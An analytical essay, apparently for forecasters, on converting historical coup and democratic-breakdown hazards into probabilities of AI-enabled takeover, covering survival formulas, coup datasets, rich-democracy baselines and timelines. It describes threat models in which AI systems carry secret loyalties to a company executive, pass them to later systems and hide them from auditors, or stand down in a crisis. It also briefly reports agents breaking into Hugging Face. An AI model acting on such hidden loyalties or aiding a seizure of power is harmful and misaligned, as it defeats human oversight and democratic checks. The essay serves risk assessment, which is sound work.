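# Converting historical coup and breakdown rates into probabilities for a short period of transformative AI

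## What the conversion is and why it is needed

Political scientists measure the risk of coups and democratic breakdowns by counting them over decades and dividing by the number of country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. Fifty countries followed for forty years make 2,000 country-years, so 40 coups among them would be a rate of 2% a year. A forecaster who asks how likely someone is to seize a state with the help of advanced AI needs a single probability for one country or a few, over a period that may last only a few years and in which past patterns may not hold.

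The conversion turns a historical annual rate of coups or breakdowns into a probability for a short period of transformative AI. Part of it is simple arithmetic that nobody disputes. The rest is judgement about whether the historical rate still applies, and most of the disagreement between forecasters is about that judgement.

The period may be short because AI could speed up research itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they list takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the challenges that would follow. If they are right, a year in that period would bring far more change than a year in the 1970s did, so the calendar year may be the wrong unit for measuring the rate.

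### The events

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Powell and Thyne, defines a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and presents a worldwide dataset based on that definition. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. The dataset excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. An attempt succeeds if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 therefore failed, because they removed Gorbachev for only three days. A rate of coups under this definition includes failed attempts as well as successful seizures of power.

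In an executive takeover, also called a self-coup, executive coup or incumbent takeover, a leader already in office removes the checks on his or her power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, said on the podcast AXRP that the leader usually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then changes the law to give the executive more power (Filan, 2025, *46*). His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. No single day marks the change, so these takeovers are harder to date and count than conventional coups. Powell and Thyne exclude them because the leader carries them out. A forecast based only on a coup rate therefore omits takeovers by incumbents, yet *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) attributes most of the risk of a tiny group controlling the future to routes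 that involve a head of government.

A breakdown is the end of a democracy by any means, including a coup or an executive takeover. Some coups are not breakdowns, such as a coup against a dictator or a failed coup against an elected president.

In an AI-enabled takeover, a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize or cement control of a state, by coup or executive takeover. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires the perpetrators to belong to the state apparatus, but people who worry about AI-enabled takeover also have company executives in mind. The historical rate relies on that definition, so it would not count a chief executive who seized a government with company robots.

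### From a rate to a probability

The hazard is the rate at which an event happens per year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is constant, and call it h. Cut a period of T years into many short slices, each of length d. The chance of the event in any one slice, given that none has come before, is about h × d, so the chance of getting through that slice is 1 − hd. The period contains T/d slices, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hd) raised to the power T/d. As the slices shrink, that expression approaches exp(−hT). The probability of the event is whatever remains:

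**P = 1 − exp(−hT)**

A constant hazard is only the simplest case. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives the general one. Let S(t) be the probability that the event has not happened by time t, and f(t) the density of events at t. The hazard is then h(t) = f(t)/S(t), which equals minus the rate of change of log S(t). Integrating from 0 to T, with S(0) = 1 because nothing has happened at the start, gives S(T) = exp(−H), where H is the integral of h(t) from 0 to T. This H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the period, and the general formula is:

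**P = 1 − exp(−H)**

A hazard of 2% a year for 5 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so P = 1 − exp(−0.10) = 9.5%. Simple addition gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it still counts countries as at risk of a first event after they have had one. Among 1,000 countries with this hazard, about 20 have a first event in the first year, which leaves 980 at risk in the second. In the fifth year only about 18 have a first event, which brings the five-year total to about 95.

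Half a percentage point hardly matters. But the gap grows roughly with the square of the cumulative hazard:

| Hazard per year | Simple addition over 5 years | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 25% | 22.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 39.3% |
| 20% | 100% | 63.2% |
| 40% | 200% | 86.5% |

For a stable democracy with an unadjusted historical rate, adding up the annual rates gives almost the same answer as the formula. The formula matters when a forecaster adjusts the rate for AI. Suppose someone judges that AI would make takeovers ten times as likely per year. Multiplying an annual hazard of 2% by ten gives 20%, which converts to a 63% probability over five years. Multiplying the five-year probability of 9.5% by ten would instead give 95%, and multiplying it by twenty would give an impossible 190%. A forecaster therefore has to apply any multiplier to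 the hazard before converting it to a probability.

Some models estimate the probability of at least one event in a year, and treating that probability as a hazard introduces a smaller error. An annual probability of 2% gives a five-year probability of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, whereas a hazard of 2% gives 9.5%. The difference is larger at 20%, where an annual probability gives 67% and a hazard gives the 63% in the table.

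The general form is needed because the hazard will probably not stay level while AI changes quickly. If the hazard is 1% a year for two years and then 4% a year for three, the cumulative hazard is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, and the probability of a takeover is 13.1%. Putting the higher-hazard years first gives the same result. The order matters if something ends the exposure early. If good safeguards end it after two years, the probability is 2.0% with the lower-hazard years first and 7.7% with the higher-hazard years first. The length of the window therefore needs to be estimated as carefully as the rate. The window is the years in which AI makes a takeover feasible and neither safeguards nor a completed takeover has ended the exposure.

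Rodríguez says the constant-hazard model is probably too simple to be useful on its own in applications. He also considers events that may never happen. Some people never marry, and some countries may never have a coup. The hazard of such an event is still well defined, but it is always higher among those who eventually have the event than in the whole population. A coup rate calculated only from countries that have had coups would therefore be too high for a country that may never have one.

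The formula also needs care when a state can fall in more than one way. Health economists often apply 1 − exp(−rt) to each risk a patient faces. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017) point out in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities* that this is always wrong where risks compete, because a patient who dies of one cause can no longer die of another. Coups and executive takeovers can compete in the same way. Suppose a democracy faces a hazard of 10% a year from successful coups and 20% from executive takeovers (figures chosen only for illustration). The probability of a breakdown by either route within five years is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. Coups make up a third of the combined hazard, so the probability that a coup ends the democracy is a third of that, or 26%. Applying the formula to coups alone gives 39%. Forecasters can add the hazards and convert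 once to get the total probability, but to get the probability of each route they have to divide that total in proportion to the hazards, which works if the hazards keep the same ratio throughout.

### Why the historical rate needs adjusting

The conversion would be straightforward if the coming years resembled the decades in the data. The main reason to doubt that they will is that people who seized or held power have so far needed other people. Soldiers had to obey or at least stand aside, officials had to carry out orders, and workers had to keep the economy going.

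That need limits a plotter even when only a small force takes part. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told Filan that a military coup depends on what soldiers expect of one another. Few want to fight their own side, so most join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have won, hoping that the claim will come true if no one objects. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the other nine tenths do not know that they all oppose it. Such attempts often fail. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup that failed, according to Powell and Thyne, because he could not gain support throughout the military. Plotters still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after much of society stopped cooperating.

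Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives this as the reason such countries rarely see even an attempted coup. The low historical rate is therefore partly a result of people refusing to help, including cases missing from every dataset because would-be plotters expected refusal and never tried. If plotters no longer needed human help, part of what kept the rate low would be gone.

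Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do this, and they name three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her. The second is secret loyalty, where AI systems appear to serve an institution but work for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. One generation of these systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI than anyone else for designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. The factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose AI workforce obeys only him could have it insert secret loyalties into later systems, and if he also had exclusive access to the best AI, he could hide those loyalties from auditors.

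A coup would not require full automation of the military. Davidson told Filan that 10% of military AI systems being secretly loyal to a plotter could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The example is uncomfortable because having robots stand down when the law is unclear sounds like a safety feature.

A broader version of the argument does not require a plotter. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part. If so, the checks on rulers could weaken before anyone tries to exploit the weakness, which would raise the hazard of executive takeovers as well as coups.

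Forecasters can't use the historical record to estimate how large this mechanism's effect would be, because no past ruler or plotter did without human help. The argument's premises could also fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time, and that the two kinds of loyalty also depended on institutions such as armies and governments deploying it. They expect that countermeasures begun early could reduce the risk to very low levels. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, whose concerns are largely the same, lists forces that could reduce the risk: competition could put equally powerful AI in many hands, and AI could make governments more transparent. There is some evidence on exclusive access. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and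 Google had all been within a few months of one another in capability. This is evidence against one company holding a long lead today, but it is little evidence on whether a few people *inside* a company or government could keep the best systems to themselves. A lead of a few months could also become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates.

The direction of the adjustment seems fairly clear to me only when those premises hold, and the argument does not determine its size.

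### The choices a forecaster has to make

Converting the historical rate into a final probability involves seven choices. Each can change the answer, and the effects of some multiply. For example, doubling both the hazard and the window quadruples the cumulative hazard.

1. **The event and its historical rate.** Attempts are more common than successes, and 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The reference class, meaning the set of past cases that serves as a guide, fixes the baseline hazard before AI comes into it.
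2. **The window.** At a hazard of 2% a year, two years of exposure give 3.9% and ten years give 18.1%.
3. **Time since the last coup or transition.** A recent coup may raise the chance of another, and a long-lived democracy may be safer than a young one. An average over all countries hides both.
4. **The hazard multiplier for lost dependence on people.** This is the factor by which AI raises the baseline hazard, and history offers the least help with it.
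5. **A break with the past.** AI may change the process so thoroughly that no multiple of the old rate describes it. The forecaster has to decide how much weight to give that possibility.
6. **One opportunity or a continuing risk.** If everything hangs on a single occasion with a 5% chance of success, the probability is 5% whether the window lasts two years or ten, and the formula above does not apply.
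7. **Several states at once.** Two states with a 9.5% risk each give an 18.1% chance of at least one takeover if the risks are independent. If the same circumstances would bring down both or neither, the chance stays at 9.5%.

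## Choosing the event and its historical rate

The world average coup rate ranges from about 2% to almost 10% per country per year, depending on the dataset and on whether plots and failed coups count. The baseline for a rich, old democracy is far lower, perhaps a few hundredths of a percent, and the evidence for it is mostly the absence of breakdowns in such countries.

### What the datasets count

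The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Powell and Thyne's list had 491 attempts by 2023, over about 12,000 country-years.

| | Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026 | Powell and Thyne, 1950 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 472 | 245 |
| Failed attempts | 408 | 246 |
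| Conspiracies | 281 | not counted |
| Total | 1,161 | 491 |

Dividing the shorter list by 12,000 country-years gives 4.1% a year for attempts and 2.0% for successes. The same denominator gives 3.9% for successful coups on the Cline list and 9.7% for all the events on it, though these rates are slightly too high because that list covers about seven more years. Over five years at a constant hazard, the lowest of these rates gives a probability of 10% and the highest gives 38%.

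Conspiracies explain only part of the gap, since the Cline list also has almost twice as many successful coups. The rest comes from how strictly the compilers applied their definitions. Powell and Thyne started with 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets and rejected 811 of them. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases. Another 167 involved no overt attempt to take power, and 153 were rebel fighting, such as the FMLN guerrillas' 1981 offensive in El Salvador. They also dropped 52 self-coups.

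The Cline Center uses a broader definition, with categories for rebels and for leaders who overthrow their own constitutional order. According to its version history, its researchers reviewed the events Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them, then added 47 more from another dataset, Colpus. An earlier Cline version, running to the end of 2023, had 1,000 events, so 113 of the 161 events added since then came from other scholars' lists. The counts will keep changing. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

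Successful coups are the natural events to count when forecasting AI-enabled takeover, because the forecast is about someone gaining control. Plots are a poor basis, since governments sometimes invent them. Attempts are useful for estimating separately how AI changes the number of attempts and their chance of success. About half of past attempts succeeded, so multiplying the 4.1% attempt rate by one half gives roughly the 2.0% success rate. The 2.0% rate already accounts for failure, so a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't discount for failure again.

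### Adding takeovers from inside

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at UCLA, has measured how much a coup rate misses by leaving out executive takeovers. The published version of his work is *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023); the detailed figures here are those of the 2021 draft, *Is democracy in danger?*

Treisman sorted past democratic breakdowns by how they happened, using three datasets that define democracy differently. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 and counts 6 or more as a democracy. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy (LIED) classifies countries by whether they meet certain electoral thresholds. Freedom House, an NGO, rates countries as free, partly free or not free, and Treisman counted any fall from "free" as a breakdown.

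| Dataset | Coup | Executive takeover | Civil war or invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| LIED | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House | 23% | 76% | 1% |

Coups make up a low share of breakdowns in Freedom House's figures partly because the figures begin only in 1972, and coups have become rarer since then. Some classifications are also debatable. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and suspended supreme court justices, and the army then removed him. Treisman coded whichever event came first, so Panama counts as an executive takeover. Even with these doubts, a baseline built from coups alone would miss about half to three quarters of breakdowns.

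For a democracy, the better event to use is breakdown by any domestic route. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) counts 28 breakdowns between 2000 and 2019. With roughly 115 electoral democracies at any one time, that is about 1.2% per democracy per year, or 5.8% over five years. However, this average rate is a poor estimate for the United States.

### Narrowing the reference class

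Most of the world's coups happened in countries unlike the ones that lead in AI. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984. Europe had 12 of the 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, according to Powell and Thyne.

Narrowing the reference class makes the past cases more like the case at hand, but it also leaves fewer events to count. One way round this is to keep all the democracies and let a statistical model adjust for how they differ. Treisman did this with Weibull survival models, in which the underlying hazard can rise or fall steadily over time and each country's characteristics multiply it up or down. The characteristics were:

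- income per person and economic growth
- years of democracy so far and the number of earlier breakdowns
- whether the country had a presidential system, and its latest democracy score
- how democratic its neighbours were, whether the Cold War was over, and how fast democracies were growing compared with other states.

Some versions added inequality, state capacity and oil and gas income, for which fewer data exist. In the main Polity model, which covered 3,656 country-years, the hazard of breakdown was about a third lower for each doubling of a country's income and about 8% lower for each extra percentage point of growth. It was more than four times as high in countries with an earlier breakdown, and much lower in those with long experience of democracy.

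Applied to the United States in the latest years with data, the models gave these annual hazards. The five-year figures apply the standard conversion.

| Event | Hazard per year | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below "free" (Freedom House) | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Stops being a democracy (V-Dem, an expert-coded dataset) | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| Stops being a democracy (Polity) | 0.04% | 0.20% |
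| Stops being a democracy (LIED) | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |

On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States was in 2018. No democracy had ever failed with an estimated hazard as low as the American one. The lowest among those that failed was 0.21%, for Greece in 1949.

Treisman also found that, excluding cases of foreign occupation, no democracy had failed with income per person above about $26,000 or after lasting more than 52 years. In 2018, the United States had an income per person of $55,000 and, by Polity's count, had been a democracy for 218 years.

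The models are good at ranking countries by risk. When Treisman fitted them to earlier data and predicted the last five years of each series, a country that broke down had at least an 84% chance, on every measure, of having a higher predicted hazard than one that didn't. The models also did fairly well on totals. With data up to 1999 and only income and state capacity as predictors, they predicted 22 breakdowns on Polity's measure between 2000 and 2018, and 22 happened. On V-Dem's measure, however, they predicted 19 and 40 happened.

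We can learn little about the United States from either test. A model can rank it correctly among the safest countries and still have its hazard wrong by a factor of ten, because there are no breakdowns among those countries to check against. The estimates in the table span a factor of 30,000. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the events, since falling to "partly free" is much milder than becoming an autocracy. The LIED figure is best read as a sign that the model is extrapolating far beyond its data. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

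The income and age limits deserve even more caution because they are the highest values at which a democracy has broken down so far, and a later breakdown could exceed them. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Treisman put the limits at $22,000 and 65 years. By 2021 the income limit had risen to $26,000, which was Hungary's income when two of the datasets stopped counting it as a democracy in 2018. The age limit had dropped to 52 years.

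Treisman argues that wealth is protective partly because it makes citizens more educated and connected, and so better able to monitor leaders and resist their power grabs. If that is right, AI that weakened this resistance would also weaken the protection that wealth gives.

### The dispute over rich democracies

Democratic erosion may be a better event to track than outright breakdown in a country like the United States. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied erosion in which an elected leader weakens both voters' control over the government and the checks imposed by courts and legislatures. They identified 23 episodes in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, including one in the United States.

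Rau and Stokes's results differ from Treisman's on almost every predictor. Older democracies were no safer from erosion than young ones, even when Rau and Stokes left out the United States. Wealth gave at best weak protection. The strongest economic predictor was income inequality, which had no clear link with breakdown in Treisman's study. Both sets of findings can be true, since the two studies cover different events and mostly different decades. So a forecaster can't take the protective effect of age from the breakdown models and apply it to the early stages of an executive takeover.

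Rau and Stokes put the predicted risk of erosion at 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States, against 4% for one as equal as Sweden. The 8.4% is the chance that such a country is *in the middle of* a spell of erosion in any given year. Spells lasted nine years on average, so new ones begin at a rate of roughly 0.084 ÷ 9, or about 1% a year. Treating 8.4% as an annual hazard would wrongly give a 34% risk over five years. The 8.4% estimate accounts for inequality but nothing else about the United States.

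Getting from erosion to a takeover requires one more number, the share of spells that end in breakdown, and here the literature is badly split:

- In Rau and Stokes's data only one of the 23 spells, Venezuela's, ended in autocracy. Applied to a 1% rate of onset, that gives about 0.04% a year.
- Brownlee and Miao found 30 cases of backsliding between 2000 and 2019, of which 8 ended in breakdown. That gives 0.27%.
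- They also cite a study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that more than two thirds of the democracies that backslid since 1900 eventually broke down. That gives at least 0.67%.

These studies define backsliding differently, so the products are only rough estimates. The lowest matches Treisman's Polity estimate partly by luck, since the match depends on a single country. Still, the comparison shows that researchers who agree on how often erosion begins can differ more than tenfold on how often democracies break down, because they disagree about how often erosion ends in breakdown. The products also leave out breakdowns that had no period of backsliding before them, which were 20 of the 28 in Brownlee and Miao's data.

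Brownlee and Miao come down on the optimistic side. They analysed 235 spells of democracy over 5,563 country-years between 1920 and 2019, and estimated the chance that an electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century would survive for twenty years at different levels of income, excluding income from oil and similar rents. Converting their survival figures into constant annual hazards gives:

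| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.6% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

Turkey is the main exception. Its democracy broke down under President Erdoğan even though the country was about 70% richer than Argentina was in 1975, previously the richest democracy to fail. Turkey is treated as an outlier because nearly three quarters of the breakdowns since 2000 happened in countries with incomes below $6,602.

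Yascha Mounk, one of several scholars who replied in the *Journal of Democracy*, objected in *The Danger Is Real* (2022) that Brownlee and Miao had been premature in listing Hungary and the United States as democracies that survived backsliding. This is a fair statistical point, because the outcome of an ongoing spell of backsliding is unknown, and counting it as a survival biases the hazard downwards. But the effect on their ratio is modest. If both countries had broken down, it would rise from 8 in 30 to 10 in 30.

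In *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), Tom Ginsburg argued for a sharper distinction between breakdown and backsliding. Nancy Bermeo's *Questioning Backsliding* (2022) asked whether changes in capitalism and party competition have altered how resilient democracies are, which matters when extrapolating from the twentieth century. *Follow the Leader* (2022) called for more attention to the ways a democracy can weaken seriously without dying.

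In their reply, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao noted that their critics generally accepted that wealthy democracies endure. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. Treisman also agrees with the critics on one point. In a 2023 talk summarised by Stanford's Europe Center, he called an American breakdown extremely unlikely but further erosion quite plausible. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) goes further and argues that older theories of democratic stability would have indicated the risk of backsliding in the United States.

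Breakdown matches AI-enabled takeover more closely than erosion does, because the definition of takeover requires someone to seize or cement control. The erosion rate indicates how often leaders begin eroding democracy, while the breakdown rate also reflects how often other people stop them. If AI weakens those people, a larger share of erosion would end in breakdown, and the past ratio between the two would no longer be reliable for prediction.

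### The event for an autocracy

China is not a democracy, so none of these rates applies to it. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, objects that some accounts of democratic decline include tightening control in China, which is not evidence about democracies. American breakdown rates are likewise not evidence about China.

An ordinary coup is one candidate. In the classification of autocracies by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, regimes run by a dominant party account for about 23% of the world's country-years and 17% of its coup attempts. That works out to about a 3% chance of an attempt each year, or 1.5% for a successful coup if half of attempts succeed. But a coup in China might only replace one leader with another who depends just as much on the party and the army.

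The more relevant event is personal consolidation, in which a sitting leader makes it impossible for colleagues, the party and the security forces to remove or overrule him. It is the autocratic version of an executive takeover. Coup datasets miss it almost by definition because a coup is usually defined as an attempt to remove the incumbent completely, as *Leadership Transitions and Survival* points out. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) does flag "auto-coups", but the category is meant mainly for elected leaders.

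A forecaster would therefore have to build the count by listing party-run autocracies year by year and marking each year in which a leader escaped the control of his colleagues. The baseline is the number of those events divided by the number of country-years in which colleagues could still have removed the leader. Once a leader has escaped, his later years in power are excluded because he cannot escape again.

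This last condition is hard to apply to China today. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, under Xi Jinping, and some observers would say he has already consolidated personal power. A forecaster who agrees needs a different baseline that measures how long such personal control usually lasts and how often it survives a crisis or a succession. AI would then matter mainly by making that control permanent.

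### Estimating a rate from zero events

For the United States, instead of using a model like Treisman's, a forecaster can count the breakdowns among only rich, long-established democracies. The count may be zero, but that doesn't mean the hazard is zero, because a rare event may not show up in a limited record.

Suppose the class contains N country-years and the true hazard is h. The chance of seeing no events is then exp(−hN). The larger h is, the more surprising the clean record becomes. To find an upper bound, set that chance to 5% and solve:

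exp(−hN) = 0.05, so h = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ **3/N**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hazard above 3/N would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

A forecast needs a best guess, which an upper bound does not provide. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for h before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√h for a rate like this, is a standard choice when the forecaster wants the prior to have little influence. After k events in N country-years, the updated distribution is proportional to h^(k − ½) × exp(−hN), which is a gamma distribution with mean (k + ½)/N. With no events, the estimate is **0.5/N**.

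With 1,500 country-years and no breakdowns, the two methods give:

| Method | Hazard per year | Probability over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (95% upper bound) | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys prior (best guess) | 0.033% | 0.17% |

The best guess is close to Treisman's Polity estimate of 0.04%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because his model draws on breakdowns in poorer and younger democracies, and this calculation does not use those breakdowns.

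The 1,500 is only an illustration. The real N depends on which country-years the forecaster counts, and may well be smaller. Twenty-five countries with thirty years each above Treisman's income limit would supply 750 country-years, which doubles the hazards to 0.4% and 0.067%. N cannot be much larger than 1,500 either, because Treisman's whole main Polity sample, rich and poor countries together, has 3,656 country-years. Even that many would give an upper bound of 0.08%.

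Counting 1,500 country-years as N = 1,500 independent trials also greatly overstates the evidence, because rich democracies since 1950 have shared alliances, trade and a long peace among themselves. If those shared conditions changed, the risk could rise in many of these countries at once.

The clean record may also be an artefact of how the forecaster chose the class. Treisman's limits lie exactly at the richest and oldest democracies that failed, so anyone who draws the line there is certain to find no failures above it, and the formulas no longer mean what they appear to mean. It is better to fix the line beforehand, at a round figure such as $20,000, and accept whatever events fall inside. Malaysia in 2014, at $22,000, would then count as a breakdown on Polity's measure, as would Hungary in 2018 on V-Dem's.

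Even the count of zero breakdowns for the United States is open to dispute. Polity downgraded the country to a non-democracy in 2020, though Treisman rejects the decision as inconsistent with Polity's own rules. Counting the downgrade as one breakdown in 1,500 country-years triples the Jeffreys estimate, from 0.033% to 0.10% a year, and raises the 95% upper bound from 0.2% to about 0.32%. The Cline Center lists the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup, but that attempt failed, so it does not belong in a count of breakdowns.

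A defensible range for the probability of an American breakdown is therefore about 0.03% to 0.3% a year, with the best guess toward the lower end. Freedom House's 0.6% is the rate for a milder event, and a forecaster who uses it should make that clear.

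## Deciding when the window opens and closes

To turn a baseline such as 0.03% to 0.3% a year into a probability for the window, a forecaster has to decide which years the window covers. That requires start and end conditions that an observer could recognise.

### Opening conditions

The window could most obviously open when AI automates AI research, when AI outperforms human experts at strategy, cyber operations or weapons design, or when autonomous systems make up a large share of a military. These events could happen years apart. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company automates AI research in 2029, a government council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers by 2032, and company executives are strong enough to seize the council by 2035. If the window closes in 2037 and the hazard is 2% a year, the probability is 14.8% for an eight-year window that opens in 2029 and 3.9%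 for a two-year window that opens in 2035.

Automated research matters because, as Forethought argues, it could speed up AI progress so much that the other capabilities arrive at about the same time. It would not be enough by itself to let anyone seize a state, and military deployment could still lag because an army has to buy robots, test them and put them into service.

Different plotters also need different things. A president who plans to replace soldiers with loyal robots needs capable AI and an army full of robots, while a company executive who plans to rely on superhuman hacking and strategy needs capable AI and sole access to it. Each route opens once all its conditions hold, and the window opens when the first route does. If the executive has sole access to capable AI in 2028 and the army is full of robots by 2034, the window opens in 2028, and the hazard rises again in 2034 when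 the president's route opens.

Secret loyalties may take longer than the capability dates suggest. Davidson told Filan that he expects hundreds of specialised systems, rather than a general-purpose model, to control drones and robots directly. A secretly loyal model would have to help design all of them so that the people it served stayed in control, while military reviewers looked for flaws. He thinks this might be impossible.

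### Current evidence on timing

The evidence is best for the automation of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to build an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. The intern still needs help; in the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

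The cyber condition may be met sooner. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in the company's safety framework.

Outside evidence points to rapid AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it relied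 on.

The finding led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

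The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked panellists whether most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% probability. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

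Part of the gap arises because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's study. The panel has also been too cautious about near-term progress. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours by the time the survey closed. The panel's definition of AGI also contributes to the gap, because it excludes an AI that a company keeps to itself, which is what a plotter with exclusive access would use.

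Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move forecasts by decades. 80,000 Hours cites an older survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human tasks by 2047, but of automating all human *occupations* only by 2116. Benchmarks may not settle the date either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters do better to define the window's opening by something observable, such as an organisation running its research without human researchers.

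The evidence since October favours the earlier dates for automated research, but not strongly enough to rule out the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much. OpenAI has already done so briefly, when it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Restrictions on a single model may delay the window less than they appear to. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59%, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

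Plans for military automation are at an earlier stage. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). October 2027 is a poor date for the military condition because it marks the opening of a headquarters, when people could still make up nearly all of the force. A forecaster should track what share of combat units could operate without human soldiers, and who can give those units orders.

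### Closing conditions

Binding safeguards would close the window if a would-be plotter could not remove them. Forethought recommends, among other measures, that militaries buy AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's AI could control a robot while a rival's AI had the power to shut it down. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. So a policy that a president can cancel lowers the hazard but does not close the window, and a window closed by law can reopen if a later government repeals that law.

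Wide diffusion of AI capability would close the routes that depend on exclusive access. Rivals might catch up, for example, if rapid AI progress fizzled out. But a president could still control military robots, because citizens with equally good AI could not install it on the government's hardware. A forecaster who expects diffusion should therefore remove only the part of the hazard that comes from exclusive access.

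A completed takeover also ends the exposure, so the conversion formula counts only the first event. The last way the window can close is if AI systems take control before any person does.

### Loss of control as a competing risk

If AI systems take over, no human can then seize the state, so the two events compete, as coups and executive takeovers do. Let h be the hazard of a human takeover and m the hazard of losing control to AI. The probability of a human takeover in a window of T years is its share of the combined hazard times the probability that either event happens:

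**P = h/(h + m) × (1 − exp(−(h + m)T))**

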